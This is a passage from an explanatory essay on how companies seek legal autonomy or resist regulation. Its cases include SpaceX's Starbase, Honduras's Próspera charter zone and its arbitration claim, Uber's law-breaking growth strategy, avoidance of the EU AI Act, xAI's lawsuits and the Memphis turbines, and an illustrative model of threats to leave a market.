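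Starbase, Texas, is the current case to watch. Elon Musk's company SpaceX already managed the roads and utilities around its rocket launch site near the Mexican border and provided schooling and medical care there, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starbase on its way to becoming an official Texas city*. In May 2025, residents voted 212 to 6 to form a city. Texas Public Radio's *City of Starbase becomes official at Elon Musk's SpaceX rocket site* (2025) reports that almost all the eligible voters worked for SpaceX. As in any city, votes are allotted by person rather than by acreage. But a company that owns the housing has a large influence over who can live and vote there, and The Independent's *Elon Musk's SpaceX launch site set to become Texas' newest city* reports that SpaceX or its employees owned all but 10 of the 247 residential lots.

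Starbase is a small general-law city, so it has only the powers that Texas law gives such cities, including zoning and property tax. It also controls road access to the nearby public beach during launches (Boise State Public Radio, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*, 2026). Atal and colleagues cite promotional documents in which the city would appoint its own environmental regulators, but these could not replace the federal ones. The Federal Aviation Administration still decides how many rockets SpaceX may launch, and the Environmental Protection Agency has found that the company broke the Clean Water Act.

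Starbase grew from about 1,000 acres to 8,100 on 21 September 2026, when it annexed 7,133 acres with 280 owners. *SpaceX's futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026) reports that the annexation was not voluntary, although at least twelve landowners signed in support. Owners who lived elsewhere had no vote in the city.

Another 444 acres came from the neighbouring city of Brownsville. SpaceX offered up to $220 million for water and sewage works if Brownsville removed the land from its city limits, and said it would go elsewhere unless the city decided quickly. Brownsville agreed in August, before it knew what the company planned to build. According to FOX 26 Houston's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed*, Starbase then annexed the site, and SpaceX is putting a $24 billion data centre and gas power plant there.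 Brownsville suspended data centre permits on 4 November, but the suspension did not apply to the site because it was already outside the city's jurisdiction.

The same threat worked less well on the county. SpaceX asked Cameron County to waive its property tax on the project for ten years in return for fixed annual payments, and warned that it would otherwise put some of its investment elsewhere. It had already started building, which made the warning less believable. The commissioners refused by three votes to two on 17 November. One of them, David Garza, told the news agency EFE that the county would be paying $48 million for each of 500 jobs (ABC Color, *Texas dice no a las exenciones fiscales que pide Elon Musk*, 2026). That figure is far too high, because it divides the whole investment by the number of jobs, while the cost to the county would have been only the tax it gave up. *Cameron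 County rejects SpaceX tax break request* (Marigny, 2026) points out that the refusal does not stop the project.

Starbase's commission is due to vote on 9 December on whether to waive property tax on the project for ten years. Two of its three members work for SpaceX. City records show that the mayor, Bobby Peden, is a company vice president (Greenwood, 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). Texas law normally requires local officials to abstain when they have a substantial interest in a business that a vote would affect. They do not have to abstain if most members of the body declare a similar interest, as can happen in a company town. A yes vote would waive only the city's tax, because each Texas taxing authority decides for itself.

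Cameron County has no power to abolish Starbase, and its commissioners said in 2025 that they could not have refused to certify it. The Texas legislature can change the powers of the state's cities, as Florida's did with Reedy Creek. *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, made halting data centre construction a central promise of her campaign. But the state's environmental agency has already given the project its air pollution permit.

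## Can a company obtain its own legal zone, and can the host country revoke it?

Some companies have wanted more independence than a town like Starbase offers, and have asked governments for exemptions from national regulation. Governments often grant limited exemptions. Honduras granted one of the strongest and then tried to revoke it.

### From customs relief to charter cities

A special economic zone is an area where the government applies different business rules from those in the rest of the country. Most zones offer lower taxes, duty-free imports and quicker permits. A shirt factory in one may pay no duty on imported cloth, but its workers would still sue it in the national courts. A United Nations agency counted at least 5,383 zones in 147 economies in 2019.

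A few zones have their own courts. Dubai's international financial centre, which opened in 2004, has its own commercial law and judges who hear cases in English. But Dubai's government set up the centre, and the criminal law of the United Arab Emirates still applies there.

A charter city would go further, with separate laws, courts and administration for a whole population. The American economist Paul Romer proposed the idea in 2009. He argued that poor countries often stay poor because of bad rules, and that people who profit from those rules block reform. A government could avoid their opposition by founding a city on empty land under a charter with better rules. Everyone there would have chosen to come. A foreign government with a good reputation would guarantee the charter to make it credible, and perhaps run the courts and police. Romer once suggested that Canada could administer a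 city at Guantánamo Bay. His model was Hong Kong, which grew rich under British rule and which China partly imitated in zones such as Shenzhen.

The main objection is that residents could not vote out the people governing them. If Canadian officials ran the police badly, only voters in Canada could remove the ministers responsible. Romer answered that people consent to the rules by moving in and can leave if they dislike them. In Hirschman's terms, exit would replace voice. That answer is reasonable for a single worker in the first year, but it is weaker for someone who has bought a flat and opened a shop, and it does not work at all for children born in the city. Citizens elsewhere in the country would also lose control of part of its territory without having agreed to it.

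Balaji Srinivasan's 2022 proposal for a "network state" reverses Romer's order. A community forms online, jointly buys scattered pieces of land and only then seeks recognition from existing states. No such community has obtained recognition, so each piece of land remains under the law of the country it is in, and a group that wants different rules still has to ask a government for a zone.

### The zone law and Próspera

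Honduras tried Romer's idea first, and he advised its government. In 2011 its Congress passed a law allowing autonomous "special development regions". Romer withdrew in 2012, after the government made a deal with a private developer without telling the oversight commission he was meant to lead. That October the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court struck the law down.

Congress then dismissed the four judges who had voted against the law. In its objections to the later arbitration, the Republic of Honduras (2024) says this happened in the early hours of the morning, with soldiers around the deputies. By January 2013 Congress had amended the constitution to allow a similar zone, the ZEDE (a Spanish acronym for "employment and economic development zone"). A detailed law followed in September, and the reconstituted chamber upheld the scheme in 2014. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of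 Human Rights held that the dismissals had violated the judges' rights.

According to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ZEDE ran its own administration, while national law still governed sovereignty, the application of justice, defence, foreign relations, elections and identity papers. A national committee approved each zone and appointed its chief official, the technical secretary.

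Erick Brimen, an American investment banker born in Venezuela, founded the company Honduras Próspera in Delaware with partners in August 2017. On 29 December it applied for a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán, where it had secured rights to buy 188 acres. The committee approved the zone the same day. The charter allowed the zone to perform nearly every function of a state except diplomacy. It provided for the zone's own taxes, police, prosecutors and prisons, and for a private arbitration centre to decide most disputes.

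This differed considerably from Romer's proposal, in which the guarantor would have been a government that answered to voters and had no land to sell. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument, describes two sources of profit: selling "governance-as-a-service" to residents for a fee, and developing land. The arbitration centre is an affiliate of the company. Under the charter, the company also appoints four of the nine members of the zone's council, and decisions need six votes, so it can block any measure that elected members want. Residents have a bill of rights, but the outside guarantee comes from an investment treaty, which protects the company's investors and gives residents no comparable protection.

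Honduras and the company dispute how much the zone governed in practice. Honduras calls Próspera a "micro-state" that makes its own laws, chooses its own currency and keeps the national police out. The company answers that ZEDEs are political subdivisions of Honduras and subject to its constitution. Honduras seems to have overstated at least its claim about the police, since the company complains that officers forced their way onto its property in 2024.

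### Repeal, and what happened to the zone

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress passed two decrees. One repealed the zone law at once. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a two-thirds vote in two successive sessions and never got the second. So for more than two years the constitution still allowed the zones, although no ordinary law provided for them.

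In September 2024, the Supreme Court settled the question under domestic law by declaring the whole framework unconstitutional *ex tunc*, as if it had never been valid. The head of the national university had brought the case before the repeal. Honduras Próspera calls the ruling unprecedented and says the government had packed the court. Honduras makes a similar complaint about the court that upheld the scheme in 2014, because its judges owed their seats to the dismissals of 2012.

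Próspera has stayed open. The Honduran newspaper La Prensa reports that firms there were still operating two years after the ruling, but without the legal framework that had attracted them. The company says that tax officials stopped processing requests from firms registered in the zone, and that a factory there cannot fully operate because customs officials block some of its imports and exports. Próspera finished one of the several residential towers it had planned. A biotechnology firm sells gene therapies in the zone, and new investors include the venture arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

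The available figures for the zone's size come from the company and are hard to reconcile. In its *Request for Arbitration* (2022), Honduras Próspera claimed to have generated hundreds of jobs; by 2025 it claimed thousands. Brimen told La Prensa that the zone had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its peak, but in its memorial the company described the 2025 total of just over 300 active firms as an all-time high. The figure of 600 may include firms that registered but never did business.

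The company also reports investments of more than $166.3 million. That figure matches the total it raised from founders and investors, so it does not show how much the company spent in Honduras. The company raised about $32.5 million of this in 2025, after the Supreme Court ruling. This suggests that the repeal did not deter every investor, although the company says it had expected to raise $500 million by then.

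### The promise that outlived the law

A government that wants foreign investment in a new city has to convince investors that its terms will last. It has good reason to offer generous terms before they build, but afterwards they cannot move their buildings, and a later government can change the terms. A legal stability guarantee is meant to solve this by promising existing investors that the old rules will apply to them for a fixed period, even if the legislature changes the law.

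Honduras Próspera relies on several promises of legal stability. The 2013 law provided that, if Congress repealed it, it would stay in force for at least ten years for investors with stability agreements, and the company signed one in March 2021. The company also says that Honduras guaranteed Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability in the zones by treaty. CAFTA-DR, Honduras's trade agreement with its neighbours and the United States, has a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles American investors to treatment as good as any other country's investors receive. The company argues that this clause entitles it to the same 50 years.

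According to the summary in ICSID's decision, the company's own agreement protects it until January 2064 or ten years after a repeal, whichever comes first. The earlier date would be April 2032. A longer guarantee, such as one of fifty years, depends mostly on the borrowed Kuwaiti clause.

A stability guarantee would give investors little protection if only Honduran courts could enforce it. CAFTA-DR therefore allows investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims damages from a state before a private tribunal. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and in this case the head of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, appointed the tribunal's president. Members of the ICSID convention must enforce a monetary award as they would a final judgment of their own courts, so a winning investor can pursue the losing state's commercial property in many countries. A purely Honduran company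 could not have used this procedure, but the three claimants are from Delaware and Texas.

The tribunal cannot re-enact a repealed law. It may order the return of property, but under CAFTA-DR the state can choose to pay damages instead. Honduras can therefore revoke the zone even if it loses the case, as long as it can pay the damages.

### The two sides' legal arguments

The company's central argument rests on the expectations Honduras created. Honduras wrote the zones into its constitution, its president advertised them at the United Nations, and officials invited Brimen to invest. The company says that abolishing the zones then denied it the "fair and equitable treatment" that CAFTA-DR requires, and that Honduras also broke the stability agreement and the charter. It claims expropriation only if Honduras takes the position that the company's rights no longer exist. Honduras may therefore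 have had a legal reason for leaving the zone's status vague, which the company also complains about.

Honduras disputes that it ever made a valid promise. It argues that Congress had to approve the zone and never did, and that the person who signed the stability agreement represented Próspera's own administration, not the state. The company replies that the signer, the technical secretary, was the state's highest official in the zone. The 2013 law did allow that official to sign such agreements. In February 2025 the tribunal left open whether the agreement binds Honduras.

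Honduras also cites the role of Juan Orlando Hernández in creating the scheme. He led Congress when it passed the zone law and was president when the committee approved Próspera. A US court sentenced him in 2024 to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, though President Donald Trump pardoned him in December 2025. His crimes do not show that anyone obtained Próspera corruptly. The dismissal of the judges is more relevant, because any careful investor in 2017 could have learned from it that the zones' constitutional basis was fragile.

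Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer interviewed by La Prensa, takes a position between the two. He thinks the Supreme Court was entitled to make its ruling retroactive, and he notes that nobody has confiscated the firms' property. But he accepts that the company has grounds for a claim, since it invested while the law was in force, and says the hard part will be proving how much it lost. This seems about right. A state cannot easily disown a scheme that it promoted and its highest court upheld, but a tribunal would still have to estimate what a half-built city would have been worth over fifty years.

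### Why the case is still undecided

Honduras first argued that the claim should be dismissed because the company had never gone to the Honduran courts. It relied on a sentence in its 1988 decree ratifying the ICSID convention that required investors to exhaust local remedies. The sentence was printed between the last article and the list of signatories. Honduras had apparently never told ICSID about this condition, and there is no sign that it had raised the condition in four earlier cases.

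In February 2025 the tribunal rejected the objection, though it accepted that the condition had been valid. CAFTA-DR has a "no-U-turn" clause, which makes investors give up local lawsuits before starting arbitration. The tribunal reasoned that Honduras could not require investors both to finish local proceedings and to renounce them. It added that going to court in Honduras would have been futile, because the Supreme Court had since endorsed the repeal in the ruling that ended the zones.

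The Wolters Kluwer legal commentary *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* finds a gap in the reasoning about the clause. An investor has three years to start arbitration and could spend part of that time in the local courts before giving up the right to continue there. Honduras's top court ruled on the repeal within two and a half years. The objection is fair, but it would not have changed the result, because the tribunal's finding of futility was enough on its own.

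Honduras then raised further objections, including that its essential security interests were at stake and that Próspera had not been lawfully established. It asked the tribunal to decide these before hearing the rest of the case. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), dated 19 March, the tribunal refused because some of the objections would have disposed of only part of the claim and the others depended on the same facts as the main dispute. The tribunal did not rule on whether any of the objections was correct, but Honduras now has to pay for a full defence before it learns whether the tribunal has jurisdiction.

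In 2023 Castro's government threatened to withdraw from the ICSID convention, accusing ICSID of mishandling the Próspera case. When it gave notice in February 2024, it faced ten pending ICSID cases, nine of which had begun since Castro's election, according to *Honduras Denounces The ICSID Convention* (Ambrose, Marchini and colleagues, 2024). The withdrawal took effect that August but did not end the Próspera case, because a state cannot cancel consent it has already given.

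After a conservative government under Nasry Asfura took office in January 2026, Honduras ratified the ICSID Convention again on 17 July, with effect from 16 August (ICSID, 2026). The government said membership would give investors legal security. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* describes objections from critics in Honduras and abroad that the move put foreign capital ahead of the country's sovereignty. Rejoining does not restore the zone law. Brimen has said he would still like to work with Honduras if it reaffirms its guarantees, but the Supreme Court's ruling would make that difficult for any government.

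### How a claim can deter a government before any award

In December 2022, the company first estimated that its losses could be "as high as US$ 10.775 billion", an upper limit that assumed Honduras would go on to destroy what remained of the business. In its memorial of October 2025, the company asked for $1.63 billion. Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026) reports that ICSID published the memorial on 15 January 2026, which is when the lower figure became widely known.

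Both figures are far larger than the sum invested, because the company is claiming the profits it expected to make. Its experts estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and was worth $63.7 million with it, and the claim is for the difference. They also valued the plan at $10.6 billion on average if everything had gone as expected. The $1.69 billion estimate is presumably lower because it accounts for the risk that the plan would have fallen short.

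Honduras's whole public budget for 2023 was about 392 billion lempiras, or roughly $16 billion. Against that budget:

- the original claim of $10.775 billion comes to about 67% of a year's public spending;
- the current claim of $1.63 billion comes to about 10%.

If ministers had thought there was only a 10% chance of losing the original claim in full, the expected cost would still have been $1.08 billion, or almost 7% of the budget. A government that valued closing the zone at less than that would have had reason to keep it open, even if it expected to win. At the claim's current figure, the same chance of losing gives an expected cost of $163 million, or about 1% of the budget. A poor country may also fear a full loss more than the expected cost suggests, since it cannot spread one enormous loss over many similar claims.

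Congress repealed the law despite the stability guarantees. One reason may be that Castro's party gained politically at once, while a later government would have to pay any compensation. The company filed its $10.775 billion claim eight months after the repeal, so that figure cannot have influenced the vote. The claim could have had more effect on the later decision about whether to close Próspera, which Honduras has never ordered. Tribunals usually award much less than investors ask for, but closure would have strengthened the case for the larger sum. It would also have eliminated local jobs, which may instead explain why Honduras has not ordered it.

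Honduras Próspera cites a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. People can oppose a policy without basing their vote on it, so the poll doesn't support the company's conclusion that opposition to the zones was never popular. The more serious defence of stability guarantees is that without them few people would build anything expensive in a country whose laws change with each government. But a guarantee long enough to reassure a city's builders also binds several future governments and the voters who elect them.

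### Freedom cities in the United States

Trump proposed a version of the charter city in March 2023, when he promised a contest to found up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. In 2025 the Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobbying group with links to Próspera, said it was discussing the idea with his administration. Supporters of the idea have suggested several legal ways to create the cities, including through agreements between states or through federal zones exempt from certain taxes and regulations. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no law to create such a city.

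Congress has broad power over federal land, so it could exempt a zone there from many federal statutes. It could not exempt the zone from the Constitution, and a later Congress could repeal the arrangement. American investors could not take their own government to investor-state arbitration, but they might have a claim if officials had promised by contract to keep the zone's rules stable. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the federal government liable for damages after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to some savings banks.

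## How do companies resist regulation without leaving?

A company that cannot get its own zone and does not want to move can still resist the rules. It may lobby against them, challenge them in court, arrange its business so that they do not quite apply, or break them and hope to change them later. The ride-hailing company Uber took the last approach in many cities.

### Changing the law as a business plan

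*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Tesla is an example, because it set out to sell cars directly to buyers when many states made manufacturers sell through dealers. The term does not cover a carmaker that lobbies against stricter emissions limits, because its business is already legal. It also excludes regulatory arbitrage, which takes advantage of the law as it stands.

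A company may start operating in a legal grey area without asking permission. If its technology is new, it can argue that lawmakers never had its service in mind. It then tries to grow "too big to ban", at a loss if necessary. Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. When regulators act, the company mobilises its users. In 2015 Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its New York app, named after the mayor, which showed the 25-minute wait that Uber claimed his plan to limit the service would cause. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. The city imposed a cap three years later.

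Barry and Pollman expect the strategy to suit businesses that can add users cheaply and contact them often. It also helps to have affluent users, whose preferences American policy tends to follow, and some users with sympathetic stories, such as a driver who was about to lose his home.

How companies resist also depends on the kind of law. A company can treat fines as a running cost, as Uber and Lyft did in Miami-Dade County, where they paid about $4 million. Prison is a stronger deterrent, and payment companies have been more cautious in states where transferring money without a licence is a crime. City and state rules are also easier to resist than national ones, because local politics costs less to influence and a company can start wherever it is most welcome. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company launched in the surrounding suburbs.

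Courts are much less receptive to this kind of pressure. The file-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo faced federal copyright suits before judges appointed for life, and both went bankrupt. Kang adds in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that popularity does little to protect a company when competitors or injured people can sue it themselves, because they do not need votes.

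### Uber and Lyft in Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft backed a petition for looser rules, which led to a public vote in May 2016. They spent more than $8 million on the campaign, lost by 56% to 44%, and stopped serving the city within days. Kang attributes the defeat to weak demand, since three-quarters of residents commuted by car and relatively few relied on ride-hailing. In surveys afterwards, most residents said they managed without much trouble, and smaller companies that accepted the fingerprint rule took over the business.

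A year later the Texas legislature took ride-hailing regulation away from cities and set statewide rules that did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned at once. Kang notes that the companies often turned to state legislators when cities resisted, because their lobbying was sometimes more effective there. But Texas legislators had their own reasons to act. They had already overridden Denton's ban on fracking in 2015, so they might have overruled Austin with less lobbying.

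### Why users protect a platform

People's everyday reliance on a company gives it what Culpepper and Thelen call "platform power". They describe this reliance for Google and Facebook, but it also helps companies like Uber. Politicians may hesitate to regulate such a company even when it runs no campaign. This protection weakens when a scandal leads people to think about the company as citizens and not just as customers. Facebook came under much more political pressure in 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns.

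Kang's less successful cases suggest that the number of people who dislike a service also matters. The electric scooter companies Bird and Lime reached 125 cities and more than 10 million rides within about a year, but their scooters cluttered the pavements and annoyed people who never rode them. The companies shut down their scooters in Santa Monica and called their users to a rally at city hall, but the city was still able to restrict them. Airbnb, which arranges short-term lets, lost support in New York as residents blamed it for noise and rising rents, and most of its guests there presumably voted elsewhere.

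### Is it wrong to break the law in order to change it?

Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, argues that the strategy is presumptively unethical in a democracy. He notes that every business expects others to respect its property, and that much of this property, such as money and shares, exists only because of the law. Business regulations belong to the same system because they set the terms on which competitors may use what they own. A hotel owner is entitled to compete only with lawful rivals, so an illegal holiday let violates that entitlement. A company that demands respect for its own legal rights while ignoring hers treats her unfairly.

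On this account, a business must obey a rule it dislikes when three conditions hold:

- someone could reasonably defend the rule in good faith;
- the business could try to change it through a democratic process, even a flawed one;
- the business itself relies on substantial property rights.

A law enforcing racial segregation fails the first condition, so Hughes thinks a business may break it. Taxi and housing rules usually meet all three conditions.

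Kang replies that such law-breaking can correct outdated rules that nobody was paying attention to. Miami-Dade required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead, which mainly protected taxi companies. Few voters would have noticed the rule if Uber had waited for permission. Because it did not wait, people could try the service before officials decided what to do about it, and the county eventually relaxed its rules for taxis too. Kang calls this a kind of referendum and accepts that the company may lose.

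His reply works best when the people who bear the costs are also the ones trying the service. A passenger can judge a bad driver, but a tenant whose rent goes up because of holiday lets next door never chose to take part in the experiment. Austin also complicates the idea of a referendum, because the companies obeyed the result by leaving, which Hughes's argument permits, and then supported a state law that cancelled it. Appealing to the legislature was legitimate and shows that they had a lawful way to change the rules, although they had built much of their political strength by operating without permission elsewhere.

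### Obeying the letter of the EU AI Act

Some companies avoid a rule without breaking it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, to the European Union's AI Act. The word refers to conduct that complies with the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. The paper gives the example of Chrysler, which designed one of its 2001 models so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck. Companies have a similar incentive under the AI Act, since compliance could add as much as 17% to development costs and fines for open violations can reach 7% of global revenue.

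They classify these strategies by the company's goal, which may be to fall outside the Act altogether, to qualify for an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or to land in a category with lighter duties. Most of their examples are predictions based on other areas of law, because the Act was still too new for much evidence.

A company can argue that its system falls outside the Act by putting a person between the software and the decision. For example, a lender might use software to score loan applicants, have a clerk sign off each score, and then say that the software only gives advice. But people tend to defer to such advice, so the applicants may be no safer. Yew and colleagues suggest that EU lawmakers state explicitly that the Act covers such arrangements. The lender's argument already looks weak, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and this requirement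 would make little sense if having an overseer exempted a system. A regulator could also check how often the clerk disagrees with the software.

Companies can also try to keep a model out of a more strictly regulated category. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Developers therefore have a reason to stay just below that threshold or make the total hard to measure. Yew and colleagues recommend technical standards for counting the computation, along with independent risk assessments. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable.

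Meta, which owns Facebook, objected openly instead. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, so Meta could refuse it, but Meta lost a convenient way to demonstrate compliance with the Act and still has all the same legal duties.

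### xAI against Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. On 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued. xAI (2026) argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to adopt the state's opinions on controversial subjects. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Its objections included the law's exception for discrimination intended to increase diversity. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a much weaker replacement.

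Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) attributes the law's collapse to the lawsuit, the federal intervention and the replacement bill together. The earlier history makes the lawsuit look less important. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law. Five other leading Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, persuaded the legislature in 2025 to delay it. In March 2026, before xAI sued, a group that Polis had convened published a framework for revising the law, and the replacement reflects the group's recommendations, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports. xAI also did not win a ruling on its constitutional arguments. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*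 (2026) notes that both sides had asked for the pause in enforcement.

The suit may have made legislators hurry, since they introduced the new bill on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other. But the state was already retreating from the law. Technology companies had criticised it since 2024 and may have influenced Polis and Weiser early on. Their influence is hard to establish because some consumer advocates also criticised the law and Polis had doubts from the start.

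The new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a company must still tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. Where commercially reasonable, it must also offer a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the software. The review requirement would address the problem of the lender's clerk fairly well.

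The effect of lobbying is easier to see in the detailed rules that the state wrote next. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that officials revised their draft after receiving more than sixty comments. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed several of the changes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. Colorado adopted the rules on 19 November, and National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) still gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date. Businesses seem to have influenced the wording of the rules without getting the later start that the Chamber requested.

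xAI did gain time, because the court's order also covers the replacement law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules' adoption to seek an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides. If xAI files, the law will probably take effect in January without anyone able to enforce it.

xAI filed a similar suit in Minnesota on 27 July 2026, days before the state's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people took effect. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. Minnesota defended its law, whereas Colorado had agreed to a pause. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

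### The turbines in Memphis

xAI has also used the first step of Uber's strategy, though with a power plant. It opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and needed more electricity than the local grid could provide. It brought in portable gas turbines and ran them without air pollution permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 of them from the air in spring 2025. The company's defence was that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year.

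In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, despite protests from nearby neighbourhoods that already had poor air quality. The federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the supposed exemption in January 2026, after the data centre had been running for more than a year. By then xAI had also installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

Structural power is a better explanation than platform power for why local officials were so patient about xAI's turbines, since Memphis wanted the investment. Platform power does not explain it, because people living near the turbines had no particular reason to depend on xAI's chatbot, Grok. But the Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue polluters, and neither popularity nor investment gives a company much protection against those lawsuits.

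### Federal pre-emption and election money

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A weak federal law could therefore free AI companies from stricter rules in many states, as the Texas legislature freed Uber and Lyft from stricter city rules. In 2025 several large technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing the ban, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out.

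After attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws failed, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the department's intervention in Colorado may be the start of pre-emption through litigation. The industry wanted fewer state rules, but the administration also had ideological reasons for opposing them. Its officials attacked Colorado's law as "woke", and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the law after Colorado had repealed it.

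AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main funders were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million, largely for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want more regulation.

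Laws are a somewhat better test of the committees' influence than the number of these candidates who won, because committees often back people who were likely to win anyway. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill the following month, after cutting it back to resemble a milder Californian law. The committee's money did not stop the bill, though the prospect of more such spending may have helped to weaken it.

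By June 2026, some in the AI industry were asking for regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies complained about the Trump administration, which they had expected to leave them alone. It had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. The executives called this improvised oversight more damaging than anything President Joe Biden had proposed, and wanted formal rules instead. They may still have wanted weaker regulation, since a single federal law could also free them from stricter state laws. But the industry had donated heavily to Trump's election, and that had not protected it from federal controls.

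## Does threatening to leave a market work?

A company that cannot stop a rule by lobbying or suing may threaten to stop serving the country. The threat is easy to make, so governments have to judge whether the company would carry it out and how much they would mind if it did.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company prefers to leave a market only if

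C + P > π,

where C is the cost of complying with the rule, P is what the precedent would cost the company if other countries copied the rule, and π is its profit in that market. A government gives in only if

p × L > B,

where p is the probability it assigns to the company's leaving, L is what the country would lose, and B is the benefit of the rule. Suppose the same company faces the same rule in two countries, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year:

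| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit (π) | 2,000 | 60 |
| Cost of complying (C) | 300 | 20 |
| Cost of the precedent (P) | 400 | 100 |
| Government's estimate of the chance of exit (p) | 5% | 80% |
| Country's loss if the company leaves (L) | 5,000 | 150 |
| Benefit of the rule (B) | 500 | 40 |

In the large market, the rule costs the company 700 in all, well below its profit of 2,000, so it stays. The government expects to lose 5% of 5,000, or 250, which is less than the rule is worth, so it keeps the rule. In the small market, the rule costs the company 120 and its profit is only 60, so it would rather leave. The government there expects to lose 120 by keeping a rule worth 40, so it gives in.

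The company would leave the small market only because complying would set a precedent. Otherwise, it would pay 20 to comply and keep a profit of 40. Threats to leave small countries are more believable because the profit at stake shrinks with the market, while the costs of complying and setting a precedent shrink less. Engineers have to build a compliance system however few people use it, and the losses from the precedent occur in other countries. Other countries are more likely to copy a large country's rules, but the company usually has much more profit to lose there.

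A believable threat can still fail if people in the small country could easily switch to a rival service. The loss might then be only 40 and the expected loss 32, so the government would keep the rule and the company would leave. A bluff can also succeed, because the government has to guess p, unlike the government in Clark, Golder and Golder's game.

Companies can also often withdraw one feature instead of leaving the market altogether. In that case, π is only the profit from that feature, which makes a threat believable even in a fairly large market. Most real cases involve partial withdrawal.

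### Paying for news

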